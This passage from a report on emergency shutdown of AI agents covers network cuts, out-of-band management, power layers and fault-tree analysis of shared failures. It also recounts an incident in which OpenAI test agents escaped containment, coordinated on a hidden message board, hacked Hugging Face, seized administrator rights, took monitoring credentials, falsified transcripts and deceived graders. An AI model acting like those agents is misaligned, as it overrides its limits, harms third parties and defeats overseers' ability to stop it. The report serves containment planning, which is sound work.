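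The second layer protects against an agent that takes control of the machine it runs on. Such an agent could change any firewall rules that machine enforces, but rules enforced elsewhere would still hold unless the agent also gained control of the systems enforcing them. OpenAI is adding controls to prevent workloads and compromised services from altering their own network boundaries or creating new paths out. These controls are as important for stopping an agent as for containing it, because an agent that can edit its boundary can reopen a connection the operator has closed.

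OpenAI aims to leave "minimal, if any, paths outward" even if a whole cluster is compromised. Its report describes the design but gives no results from testing the finished system, so it doesn't show that the design meets this aim. The two layers could also share weaknesses unrelated to the agents. For example, if the same administrators configure both through one login, a mistake or a stolen password could open both.

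Ostrey could build a modest version with a Kubernetes policy around each agent and a network access control list around the agents' subnet. Different people should have permission to change each one, and none of the agents' credentials should allow either change.

### Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021

Facebook once disconnected its own data centers by accident, and the incident is a good example of how a very wide network cut affects the people who make it. According to an engineering account published the next day (Facebook, 2021), someone issued a command during routine maintenance to assess the capacity of the backbone, the company's private network linking its data centers. The command instead took down every connection in the backbone. An audit tool should have blocked it, but a bug let it through.

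A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers sat in smaller facilities and were designed to withdraw their BGP announcements if they couldn't reach the data centers, since that normally meant a local fault. This time none of them could, so they all withdrew their announcements. The servers still worked, but nobody outside could use them to look up Facebook's addresses.

*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx, describes the outage as seen from the network company Cloudflare. A burst of routing changes began at about 15:40 UTC, and Facebook's domain name stopped working about ten minutes later. It returned at 21:20, after five and a half hours. Some of Facebook's addresses remained routed throughout, though people who needed the name couldn't use them. This matters to anyone who withdraws routes to stop an agent, because an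 agent that already has a numerical address doesn't need to look it up and could still reach it if it remains routed.

Facebook's engineers could not access the data centers remotely because the network was down. Many of their internal tools for investigating the outage depended on DNS and failed too. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* adds that employees were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's security login. Facebook sent engineers to the data centers in person, where they lost more time because the buildings were hard to enter and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access. They could not confirm the cause and restore the backbone until they had gained access on site.

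The machines had stayed on. Power use reportedly dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centers, presumably because requests from users had stopped arriving. A training run or a group of agents using a local model would not necessarily have slowed down. If Facebook had been trying to stop harmful agents, the outage would have protected most of the outside world within minutes, but Facebook would then have been unable to stop the agents or even count them, possibly for hours. Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, also lost access to its own management network in a 2022 outage.

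An operator should therefore use the narrower stops before a wide cut if there is time. If engineers at Ostrey close Northfield's outside connection first, their order to end the jobs may not get through. If payments are going out too fast to wait, they can cut the connection first, but they then depend on stops that need no further order. The five-minute permits would expire if the flag service is on the other side of the cut, but the model copies and any programs the agents had already started would keep running until someone reached them another way.

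Reconnecting also needs care. Facebook's staff feared that restoring everything at once would cause a surge in traffic and power use, so they brought services back gradually. They had practiced this in drills that took a service, a data center or a whole region offline, but never the entire backbone.

### Keeping a way in for the operators

The obvious precaution is an out-of-band path, a management connection that doesn't use the production network or its login system. Facebook had one, but it failed along with the main network, and the company's account doesn't explain why. In *FB Outage AAR I*, a message to a mailing list about outages, Metz (2021) guessed that staff had no list of the out-of-band equipment's numerical addresses and were relying on DNS to look them up. If that guess is right, a printed list might have saved hours, and an out-of-band path can depend on the production network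 even when it has its own cables.

Ostrey's engineers could cut Northfield off and, if they had a working path, still see which machines were on, restart them, and check that the agents were gone. Without that path, they would have to drive to the data center or rely on its staff.

The agents might also be able to use a path that survives the cut. The management controller in a server can restart the machine and change how it starts up, so it would be a valuable target. An agent with access to the path might send a message out or undo the cut. OpenAI now advises assuming that models may attack "the control environment itself", and recommends extra controls against such attacks. Facebook had hardened its systems against intruders, which slowed its recovery from an outage, but it still considered the trade worthwhile because such outages should be rare.

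The greater risk depends on what the agents can do. Ostrey's agents fill in forms and pay fees, so a mistake that nobody can stop in time is more likely than an attack on a management controller. For a laboratory testing a model's hacking skills with some safeguards off, an open management path could be the greater risk.

A path that is normally switched off reduces both risks. Ostrey could connect a mobile modem to the management controllers at each site and leave it powered off. The data center's staff would switch it on after a phone call and a call back to a number agreed in advance. If that took ten minutes, Ostrey's weekday time to halt would rise from 40 minutes to 50, still within its limit of 60. A 90-minute drive to the site would exceed that limit. If drills and emergencies kept the modem on for ten hours a year, outsiders could reach it about 0.1 percent of the time.

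That figure offers less protection against Ostrey's own agents, because the modem would be on during an emergency, when they are most likely to be misbehaving. The machines that run agents should therefore be unable to open connections to the path. The path should accept only a few commands, such as reporting a machine's state, restarting it and switching it off, and reopening the production network should require a person at the site. The path's credentials should be separate from Ostrey's login system, and its addresses should be on paper. A laboratory that doubts it can defend even this limited data path could instead keep only a telephone line to someone who can open a breaker by hand.

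## Cutting the power

Opening a breaker by hand needs no login and no working network, so the power layer has fewer dependencies in common with Ostrey's other layers than they have with one another. But opening the wrong breaker may leave the computers running, because data centers have equipment that keeps them on when a supply fails, and it works just as well when someone cuts the supply on purpose.

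### From the grid to the server

Electricity reaches a large data center at high voltage, and transformers step it down. Switchgear, a set of large breakers and switches, connects the building either to the grid or to its own generators. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over at once if the incoming supply fails. Distribution units after the UPS split the current into circuits for the racks, and power strips in each rack feed the servers. Most servers have two power supplies on separate circuits, called the A and B feeds, so that one can fail without stopping the machine.

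A cut stops a server only if no working source remains between the cut and the server, and only if it covers both feeds.

| Where someone cuts | What stops | What could keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | One server | Nothing, until someone sends a start command |
| Rack breakers | The servers in one rack | The second feed, or a battery in the rack |
| Room | All tenants' servers in the room | Rack batteries outside the room's shutdown circuit |
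| Building, after the UPS | All tenants' servers in the building | Rack batteries, or a circuit missing from the plans |
| Grid connection | Usually nothing at first | Batteries, generators, on-site turbines |

The management controller is a small separate computer inside the server that stays on whenever the server is plugged in. It can signal the operating system to shut down, or it can force the power off without relying on any software on the server. A script can force off hundreds of servers within seconds. This is the most precise way to cut power, and it leaves other tenants' servers running. However, it depends on the management network and a password, and anyone who can switch a server off this way can also switch it back on.

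Opening rack breakers takes longer. Suppose Ostrey has 12 racks at Northfield with two breakers each, and an engineer calls the data center to have them opened. The call and identity check take five minutes, the technician needs six to reach the racks, and the 24 breakers take half a minute each. With the weekday figures for detection, decision and confirmation, the total is 10 + 15 + 5 + 6 + 12 + 10 = 58 minutes. That is within Ostrey's 60-minute limit, provided Quayside's staff work at the same time and both sites have an up-to-date list of Ostrey's racks. If the technician has to trace cables to identify Ostrey's machines, the halt will be late.

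### What happens when the grid connection opens

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a part failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia, and demand on the grid suddenly dropped by roughly 1,500 megawatts. The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, found that all of the lost demand came from data centers. Their own controls had moved them to backup power, and no utility equipment had disconnected them. Data Center Dynamics put the number of data centers at 60 in *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*.

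Automatic equipment tried repeatedly to put the faulty line back into service, so the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for at most 66 milliseconds each time. Many data centers count such dips and switch to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute. They then stay on backup power until someone switches them back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts left the grid, and they did not return for hours.

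NERC doesn't measure how much computing continued, but the transfer is meant to keep computers running. An official watching only the grid's meters would have seen the same drop if all those data centers had halted.

NERC describes several kinds of backup equipment that can keep a server running after its grid power is cut. A central UPS typically carries two to five megawatts, and its batteries only have to last until a generator starts. A smaller unit of three or four kilowatts can sit in the rack, so opening the breaker that feeds the rack leaves the servers running on that battery. Some sites use a spinning flywheel that supplies power while a clutch connects a diesel engine. After a disturbance, the flywheel type usually stays off the grid until someone transfers the load back.

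Suppose Northfield's generators have fuel for 48 hours. If the utility disconnected the site from the grid and nobody did anything else, Ostrey's agents could go on paying out $10,000 a minute for two days, or $28.8 million. The site's staff could stop them at building level by opening the breakers on the output side of the UPS. They could also keep the generators from starting, but the agents could then run until the batteries ran down.

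Some AI sites don't depend on the grid even in normal operation. xAI, for example, has run gas turbines at its Memphis site. Texas regulators have approved an AI data center that will share a grid connection with a wind farm (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). Disconnecting the whole property from the grid at such a site may leave the generator and the computers connected to each other. Whether the computers could then keep running depends on the equipment, since a wind farm alone does not supply steady power.

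A much larger transfer happened in Virginia on July 22, 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts it at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest that PJM, the region's grid operator, had experienced. Preliminary findings by Dominion, the local utility, suggest that about 2,970 megawatts of demand disconnected first, which raised the voltage, and that the high voltage caused about 1,099 more megawatts to disconnect about a minute later. Customers moved their demand back to the grid within 30 minutes. According to PJM, one of its committee chairs said of the data centers, "We feel they are disconnecting too early."

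Neither event caused a blackout. But a government that ordered many large data centers off the grid in the same minute would cause the same kind of disturbance, and the second step shows that the grid might lose more load than the government had planned for. It would be better for the sites to reduce their demand in stages, if the emergency allowed it.

### One button for a room

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, mainly so that firefighters don't have to work among live equipment. In the United States, Article 645 of the National Electrical Code is optional, but a room that uses its more relaxed wiring rules must have a control that disconnects all the computers and the cooling that serves only that room. The control must be accessible in a fire, and it must also disconnect the UPS batteries from the equipment they supply. There is an exception for certain critical facilities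 with smoke detection, fire suppression and trained staff always available. An operator who fears accidental shutdowns can therefore have a room without a button, so Ostrey shouldn't assume that Northfield has one.

The button carries very little current. Pressing it operates a relay, which signals a small coil in each of several breakers, and each coil releases a spring that opens its breaker. One press can disconnect the A feed, the B feed, the UPS output, the batteries and the cooling. The generators may still start, but their power can't reach the room.

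This makes the button far faster than a technician opening 24 breakers, but it also makes every supply depend on one relay and one set of wires. If the coils need power to work, a broken wire can disable the button, and nobody may notice until they press it. The opposite design keeps a signal flowing and opens the breakers when the signal stops, so a broken wire is noticed immediately because it shuts down the room.

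Accidental power cuts have been expensive. In January 2005 someone mistakenly pressed the emergency button at a Seattle data center that housed LiveJournal, an early blogging site. The site took about a day to recover because its staff had to check the databases. In May 2017 a power supply was disconnected by mistake at a British Airways data center. The airline said that the power then came back in an uncontrolled way and damaged equipment, and its parent company put the cost at about £80 million. People who have been through such an accident tend to put a cover over the button, and sometimes a lock. Lifting a cover takes only a second in an emergency, but a missing key could delay the shutdown by an hour.

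### Other tenants, cooling and lost data

If Ostrey's racks share a room with other tenants, pressing the button could stop hospitals' booking systems along with the port fee agents. Northfield's owner would probably hesitate to press it, and might breach a contract by doing so. Ostrey can make the decision easier in advance by renting a separate room or putting its racks on breakers that feed nobody else. Its contract should also state that the data center company will cut Ostrey's power on a verified request, and that Ostrey will bear the cost if the request is mistaken.

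Cooling should stop last. Some racks of AI chips can overheat within minutes of losing coolant, so a building-level cut that stops the pumps but leaves the servers on UPS power risks damaging the hardware. The chips would slow down and eventually switch themselves off, but this is a poor way to stop an agent because nobody can predict exactly when it will happen.

A sudden power cut also erases whatever is only in memory. The model survives because its file is on disk, but Ostrey could lose the agents' latest records, including which port fees they had already paid. Databases may need repair, and investigators lose any unsaved evidence. If there is time, Ostrey should end the scaffolds and cluster jobs first, then force the servers off through their management controllers, and open the breakers last. If payments are going out and the earlier steps fail, it should stop trying to save data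 and open the breakers immediately.

This order also affects what happens when power returns. Operators can usually set a server to start, stay off, or return to its previous state. With the third setting, a server that the management controller switched off stays off when the breaker closes, but one that was running when the breaker opened starts again. Its agents then resume unless someone has set their number of copies to zero. A technician can padlock the breakers open, but whoever removes the padlocks needs to know that the cluster's instructions have changed.

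Turning many servers back on at once creates a surge in power demand. NERC recommends that agreements between grid operators and large customers specify how fast the load may return, and a data center needs a similar plan for its own circuits. Ostrey's staff should turn on a few servers first, while the network is still cut, and check what starts.

### The Texas power to disconnect

Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) allows the state's grid operator to have large data centers disconnected. The law is meant to prevent blackouts when electricity runs short and doesn't mention the behavior of AI systems, but it requires some of the equipment a government would want for halting one.

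The strongest provision covers "firm load shed", when the grid operator has to cut off customers because supply can't meet demand. The local utility must have a procedure for cutting demand during such an event from most large customers that connect directly to the transmission network after December 31, 2025. Any equipment this requires must be in place before the customer connects. The utility must confer with the customer "to the extent feasible" to coordinate the cut. Certain critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities are exempt.

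Another provision applies to new or expanded sites above a threshold, normally 75 megawatts, with backup generators that can supply at least half of their demand. Once the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has used almost all its other options, it can have the utility order these sites to reduce their demand or start their own generators, whichever they choose. A data center can therefore fully comply by starting its generators, while keeping every agent running.

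The same is likely in a firm load shed, because the utility's switch is on the grid side of the batteries. According to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026), ERCOT can curtail the "net consumption" of sites with backup generators, which is the electricity they draw from the grid. The law does not forbid customers to make up the difference on site. It also sets up a voluntary program that pays sites of at least 75 megawatts to reduce demand, which Utility Dive reports they could do by switching to backup generation. The program gives participants at least 24 hours' notice, while Ostrey has one hour for an entire halt.

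Regulators can add their own conditions for data centers beside an existing power plant. The wind farm order requires rapid curtailment in a grid emergency, but even this order is triggered by a shortage of electricity. Wilden reports that it could become a template for others.

The law took effect in June 2025 and must be put into practice by the end of 2026, according to POWER. The state's Public Utility Commission adopted its standards for connecting large customers only on September 18, 2026, after softening an earlier draft (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). In July it had also approved "ride-through" rules, which cover how data centers stay connected during a brief dip instead of switching to backup power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). Ride-through makes the grid steadier but doesn't affect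 whether anyone can stop the computers.

To use the Texas arrangement to stop an AI system, the state would need a legal ground other than a power shortage, an order that covers on-site generation and batteries, and a way to check compliance inside the building. The remote switches are useful, but they cut only grid power, so the computers could keep running on those on-site sources.

### Guillotine: disconnection and destruction by design

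*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for AI models that might try to escape. A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines and controls what each one can reach. This one would run on special chips with two groups of processor cores, one for the model and one for the hypervisor. The hypervisor's cores could pause the model's cores, inspect their memory and power them down. The model would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory.

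An operator could place the model at one of six isolation levels:

| Level | What happens | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model works under the normal restrictions | Not needed |
| Probation | The hypervisor limits inputs or outputs, or logs more | Vote |
| Severed | The model loses all outside connections but its cores stay on | Vote |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect network and power cables | Vote, then reconnect |
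| Decapitation | As offline, but the switches damage the cables | Vote, then replace the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the equipment | Impossible |

The Severed level only isolates the model so that investigators can examine it. Offline is the first level that halts the model, and it also powers down the hypervisor.

Seven administrators would control the levels. Any three could move the model to a stricter level, but five would have to agree to relax the isolation. The hypervisor software could tighten isolation without a vote but could never loosen it. The hypervisor and the administrators' console would exchange regular signals, and if either stopped receiving them, the system would go offline. This extends the logic of Ostrey's five-minute permit to the power supply, but a faulty cable could switch everything off. Requiring three people protects against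 one mistaken or manipulated administrator, but it may be slow, since Ostrey already needs 45 minutes to get a decision from one manager on a Sunday night.

Mickens and colleagues propose this design in a workshop paper and report no prototype, no chip and no test of a kill switch. Parts of the design have precedents, such as small hypervisors that researchers have mathematically proved free of certain errors, but the separate cores would require new processors. The paper also does not work out how its switches would deal with batteries and generators, which would make it harder to cut the power in a real building.

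Physical damage would add a halt that no command can reverse, which the offline level lacks. If a cable is severed, the halt lasts at least until someone arrives with a new one. Destroying the whole site makes the halt permanent there, but it also destroys the evidence and leaves copies of the model elsewhere untouched. For an operator like Ostrey, a padlock on an open breaker gives most of the benefit of decapitation for a few dollars.

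### How straightforward is it?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, have considered what governments could do in an emergency, such as a rogue AI or a large cyberattack. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write that shutting down AI systems is "relatively technically straightforward" if the systems are contained to data centers.

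This is right as a statement about engineering. Breakers, relays and padlocks are old technology, and none of the obstacles in Virginia or Texas is a scientific problem. A data center's own staff know where the batteries are and can cut the power downstream of them. In their preliminary ratings, the researchers also see no technological hurdle to restricting AI at the data center level.

But the word "technically" leaves out many steps, including making the decision, making the telephone calls and getting into the building, which Facebook's engineers found hard in 2021. Ostrey can rehearse these steps at its two sites. A government dealing with hundreds of sites, owned by companies that haven't rehearsed them, would find them much harder and would also have to consider the grid.

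The condition about data centers matters even more. Confirming that it holds requires knowing which machines are running the system. Barnett and colleagues treat finding a rogue AI's hardware as a separate task that could be very difficult or "effectively impossible". They consider it unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread to personal computers. The methods they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area.

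Those methods could do enormous harm. Gruetzemacher puts shutting down power infrastructure in the most severe of his three classes of response, for cases where the alternative is an existential disaster, and warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment. He also points out that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, which could start again after the emergency. Copies on battery-powered devices such as laptops would survive a regional blackout.

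## A halt carried out in practice: OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left the environment they were supposed to stay in and reached the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI stopped the tests twice that month. The first stop lasted about two days, and the agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. The second began on July 19 and took ten days to reach the last known copy of the main model. That model was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part in the break-in.

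Nearly everything known about the two stops comes from OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on July 7 to July 13, and OpenAI's response was outside its scope. OpenAI's own report describes fairly fully what the responders did but rarely explains why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

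### Two earlier chances

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to the hacking evaluation and found agents exchanging messages and reaching further into the network through a shared service that supplied their software packages. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not necessary.

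Detection therefore worked two weeks before the break-in, but the decision stage failed. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. The responders may have expected strange network activity from a hacking test and seen no reason to stop it.

OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit on November 16 alleging that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

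### The first stop, July 5 to July 8

Late on July 4, the agents used the package service so heavily that it failed. Responders investigating the outage the next day discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over the service. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they also removed a credential that many workloads shared, blocked the route to administrator rights and restricted the requests agents could make. A rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect.

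OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached an outside website. The 47 hours probably overstate how well the repair worked, because the hacking evaluations were paused for much of that time. The earliest transcripts METR received begin at around 21:00 UTC on July 7. If the new runs started then, agents got past the repair in about three hours.

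The responders had closed a route they knew about, but the repair did not change the agents themselves. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access, and its later review found that training had reinforced this kind of unauthorized communication. By the afternoon of July 8, agents had found another route and built a new board.

The first stop lasted as long as it needed to, because the agents stayed stopped until OpenAI approved the restart. OpenAI's mistake was to approve it when the company had repaired the service but had not established that the service could contain these agents. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. On-call responders had seen agents using the board eight days earlier, but the people deciding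 on the restart apparently did not know this.

### A mass exit and a lockout

The new runs involved tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. The eleven agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. METR thinks an outside process probably killed the agents, because so many stopped together and none had mentioned that their budgets were about to run out. It didn't examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this, and OpenAI's timeline doesn't include the event.

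This wasn't a halt, whatever its cause, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack and the remaining agents continued it without the coordinators. Later that day the agents took more credentials from Hugging Face, and shortly after midnight they copied some of its source code.

Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on July 13. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to end the agents' access to a customer's workload they had been using as a base. In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems.

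The lockout ended the break-in, but the agents kept running. In METR's transcripts, one agent received an error message, concluded that the service was probably overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover. Another considered telling the board that a credential no longer worked. From July 13 to July 19, agents attacked OpenAI's own research network.

### The second stop, from July 19

On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package service. The agents gained a great deal of access before the responders began stopping them:

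| Time (UTC) | Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 19, 12:03 | | Monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents gain full control of an internal machine |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |
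| July 20, 00:55 | 12 h 52 min | Responders delete the administrator account |

If OpenAI had met Ostrey's 60-minute limit, the agents would have stopped before they took any of the steps in the table. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule is meant to shorten such delays, but responders can follow it only if they know what to pause. On July 19 they started with an alert about accounts and only later connected it to the hacking evaluation. OpenAI doesn't say when, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay was spent finding the source and how much deciding to act.

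It also does not give the time the last run ended. The 5 hours and 34 minutes cover only the period before the responders began to stop the agents, so the time to halt was longer.

In the first hours of July 20, responders ended six pods, disabled 311 repositories (storage areas in the package service) and removed 22 administrator accounts. These figures count things that the agents had created or used, so they don't show how many agents OpenAI stopped. The six pods, which models had started on the cluster, were separate from the evaluation runs. The administrator account in the table remained for more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs, and any agent that was still running and knew its password could have used it.

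On July 20, OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running. It initially denied all outbound network access to workloads in the research environment where the agents ran. It also cut those workloads off from the package service, which it later removed from the environment.

During that day's clean-up, OpenAI also learned that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because someone had used them in the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had locked the agents out a week earlier.

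### Shutting down the model

Blocking the evaluation stopped one use of the research model, but the model was still available for other work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first saw the incident mainly as a security issue. That may be why the first measures dealt with accounts, servers and connections, and the measures against the model came later.

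By July 23, all workloads using the model's family were "reported shut down", according to OpenAI's technical report, and the company had locked the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) for the main research model and models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down the overlooked checkpoint from the same family.

The first two dates are hard to reconcile. If every workload in the family had ended by July 23, little should have been left to stop on July 25. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the earlier reports may have been incomplete, or the later order may have added the derived models.

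On July 28, the day before the last shutdown, OpenAI said publicly that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research prototype. A reader would reasonably have concluded that no version of it was still running, but one checkpoint was not shut down until the next day. The statement may still have been literally true, since that checkpoint could have been a different version from the one OpenAI was describing. OpenAI describes no harm from the remaining checkpoint and doesn't say who or what was using it.

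Stopping the last known copy took ten days from the alert on July 19, or 32 days from June 27, when responders had found the agents' activity and could have stopped the evaluation.

Other models were involved besides the main one. OpenAI stopped GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking evaluations but kept the product on sale with its normal safeguards. Some of the agents active on July 19 used another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether its shutdowns of July 23 and July 25 covered that model. The evidence therefore supports the claim that OpenAI halted this evaluation and, by July 29, every known copy of the main research model, but not that it halted every model that took part.

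### Which layers OpenAI used

OpenAI doesn't sort its measures by stop layer, so the second column of this table is an inference from its descriptions:

| When (UTC) | Layer | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 5–6 | Access | Revoked the agents' credentials and removed a shared one | Closed one route to administrator rights |
| July 5–6 | Network | Rebuilt the package service and restricted requests | Agents regained outside access 47 hours after the rebuild |
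| July 19, from 17:37 | Agent program or cluster jobs | Began stopping active runs | No finishing time given |
| July 20, first hours | Cluster jobs | Ended six pods | Removed pods that models had created |
| July 20, first hours | Access | Removed 22 administrator accounts | Closed known accounts |
| July 20, first hours | Network | Disabled 311 repositories | Closed the agents' message channels |
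| July 20 | Agent program | Blocked new runs of the evaluation | Evaluation stayed disabled |
| July 20 | Network | Denied outbound traffic | Closed the normal routes out of the research environment |
| By July 23 | Cluster jobs and access | Shut down the model family's workloads and locked the weights | Missed one checkpoint |
| July 25 | Cluster jobs | Stopped training and inference for the main model and derived models | The missed checkpoint was still in use |
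| July 29 | Cluster jobs | Shut down the remaining checkpoint | Stopped the last known copy |

The block on new runs was the part of the July response closest to a lasting stop flag, because a forgotten script could no longer restart the evaluation.

OpenAI does not describe cutting power. The affected cluster was a managed service in a public cloud, so OpenAI would probably have had to ask the cloud provider to switch off the physical machines, which other customers may also have been using. The closest OpenAI came was wiping and reinstalling the machines it knew the agents had compromised. Like a power cut, this removes anything running on a machine, but it depends on the control plane and on knowing which machines to wipe.

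The network measures have lasted the longest. OpenAI paused frontier training again in September and restarted it on October 1. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company now trains these models without internet access and gives agents an offline collection of web pages instead.

### Stopping agents that have administrator rights

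By the late afternoon of July 19, the agents had administrator control of the research cluster and credentials for its cloud identity and secrets services. They had also created network entry points that might have exposed part of the internal system to the internet. The secrets they had read included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Detection and the controls at the cluster job, access and network layers therefore depended at least partly on systems the agents had reached.

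The agents had administrator rights, so they could have replaced any pods that responders ended. Removing accounts was not enough either, because the agents had been able to issue themselves new administrator credentials. OpenAI began rebuilding the entire cluster, along with its database and storage, presumably because it could no longer trust any of them. OpenAI doesn't say when it finished rebuilding.

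The alert at 12:03 came from a monitoring tool, and about two and a half hours later the agents obtained that tool's sensor credentials. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials. If the agents had obtained them earlier and used them to silence the tool, the response might have started much later.

Even so, the responders stopped the evaluation. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to restart runs that responders had ended or otherwise hinder the responders. It found that the models had tried to deceive the automated graders of their tasks, but saw little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. METR also found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the evaluation's scorer. The July halt is therefore evidence that OpenAI could stop agents that had powerful access but weren't using it to stay running. It would have been a much harder test if the agents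 had used that access to resist.

The evidence that the agents didn't resist depends partly on records they had tried to falsify. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

The physical separation of the system may also have helped the responders. The compromised cluster ran the virtual machines in which agents carried out their actions, and OpenAI doesn't report that agents took control of the machines that ran the models. If those machines were separate and secure, the responders could have cut the agents off from the model even while the agents controlled the cluster. The NCSC recommends this kind of separation. OpenAI doesn't say whether the responders cut off access to the model in this way on July 19.

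The danger to monitoring is now less hypothetical. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

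## Finding the causes that disable several layers at once

When OpenAI's responders began stopping agents on July 19, the agents already had administrator rights on the systems behind several stop layers. An operator can look for shared weaknesses like this in advance with a table and simple logic.

### Listing what each layer needs

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each layer, write down everything it needs in order to work: a way to detect trouble, someone to decide, a login, a path for the command, working software, electricity, and staff on site.
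2. Write down what each of those things needs in turn, and continue until the list stops growing.
3. Mark every item that appears under more than one layer.
4. For each marked item, ask how it could fail and whether the agents would keep working if it did.

The table below describes Ostrey as it is now, without a separate flag service, an emergency modem or a telephone arrangement with the data centers. Ostrey's login system and scheduler run at a third site. The management link, a private connection, carries commands to the machines at Northfield and Quayside. Token revocations travel over the ordinary internet.

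| What the layer needs | Agent program | Access | Cluster jobs | Network | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment monitor | x | x | x | x | x |
| Duty manager's decision | x | x | x | x | x |
| Login system | x | x | x | x | x |
| Electricity at the third site | x | x | x | x | x |
| Management link | x | | x | x | |
| Agent team's stop script | x | | | | |
| Payment server that checks tokens | | x | | | |
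| Scheduler | | | x | | |
| Firewall | | | | x | |
| Data center staff | | | | | x |

The power layer depends on electricity at the third site because Ostrey requests a power cut through portals that use its login system. Finding this dependency requires the second step.

An item with five marks could disable every layer, but may not do so each time it fails. If the third site loses power, Ostrey's administrators can't log in, but the agents' tokens also expire within an hour. A partial failure would be worse, because the system could keep renewing the agents' tokens while administrators couldn't log in or change permissions. The fourth step therefore has to cover each way an item can fail.

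### From the table to the cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. It connects events with AND gates, where every event below must happen to cause the one above, and OR gates, where any one of them is enough.

Ostrey's unwanted event is that the agents can still send payments 60 minutes after the first detectable sign of trouble. All five layers have to fail for that to happen, so an AND gate joins them. Each layer fails if any of its needs fails, so each has an OR gate beneath it. The failures are:

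- **D:** the monitor misses the odd payments
- **M:** the manager doesn't order a halt in time
- **L:** administrators can't use the login system, but it still renews tokens
- **K:** the management link is down
- **a:** the stop script misses some agents
- **b:** the payment server keeps accepting revoked tokens
- **c:** a forgotten Deployment restarts the agents
- **d:** open connections survive the new firewall rule
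- **p:** staff at one data center don't open the right breakers in time

A power failure at the third site is left out because the tokens would then expire on their own, but a failure partway through an emergency could still delay the halt.

| Layer | Fails if any of these happens |
|---|---|
| Agent program | D, M, L, K, a |
| Access | D, M, L, b |
| Cluster jobs | D, M, L, K, c |
| Network | D, M, L, K, d |
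| Power | D, M, L, p |

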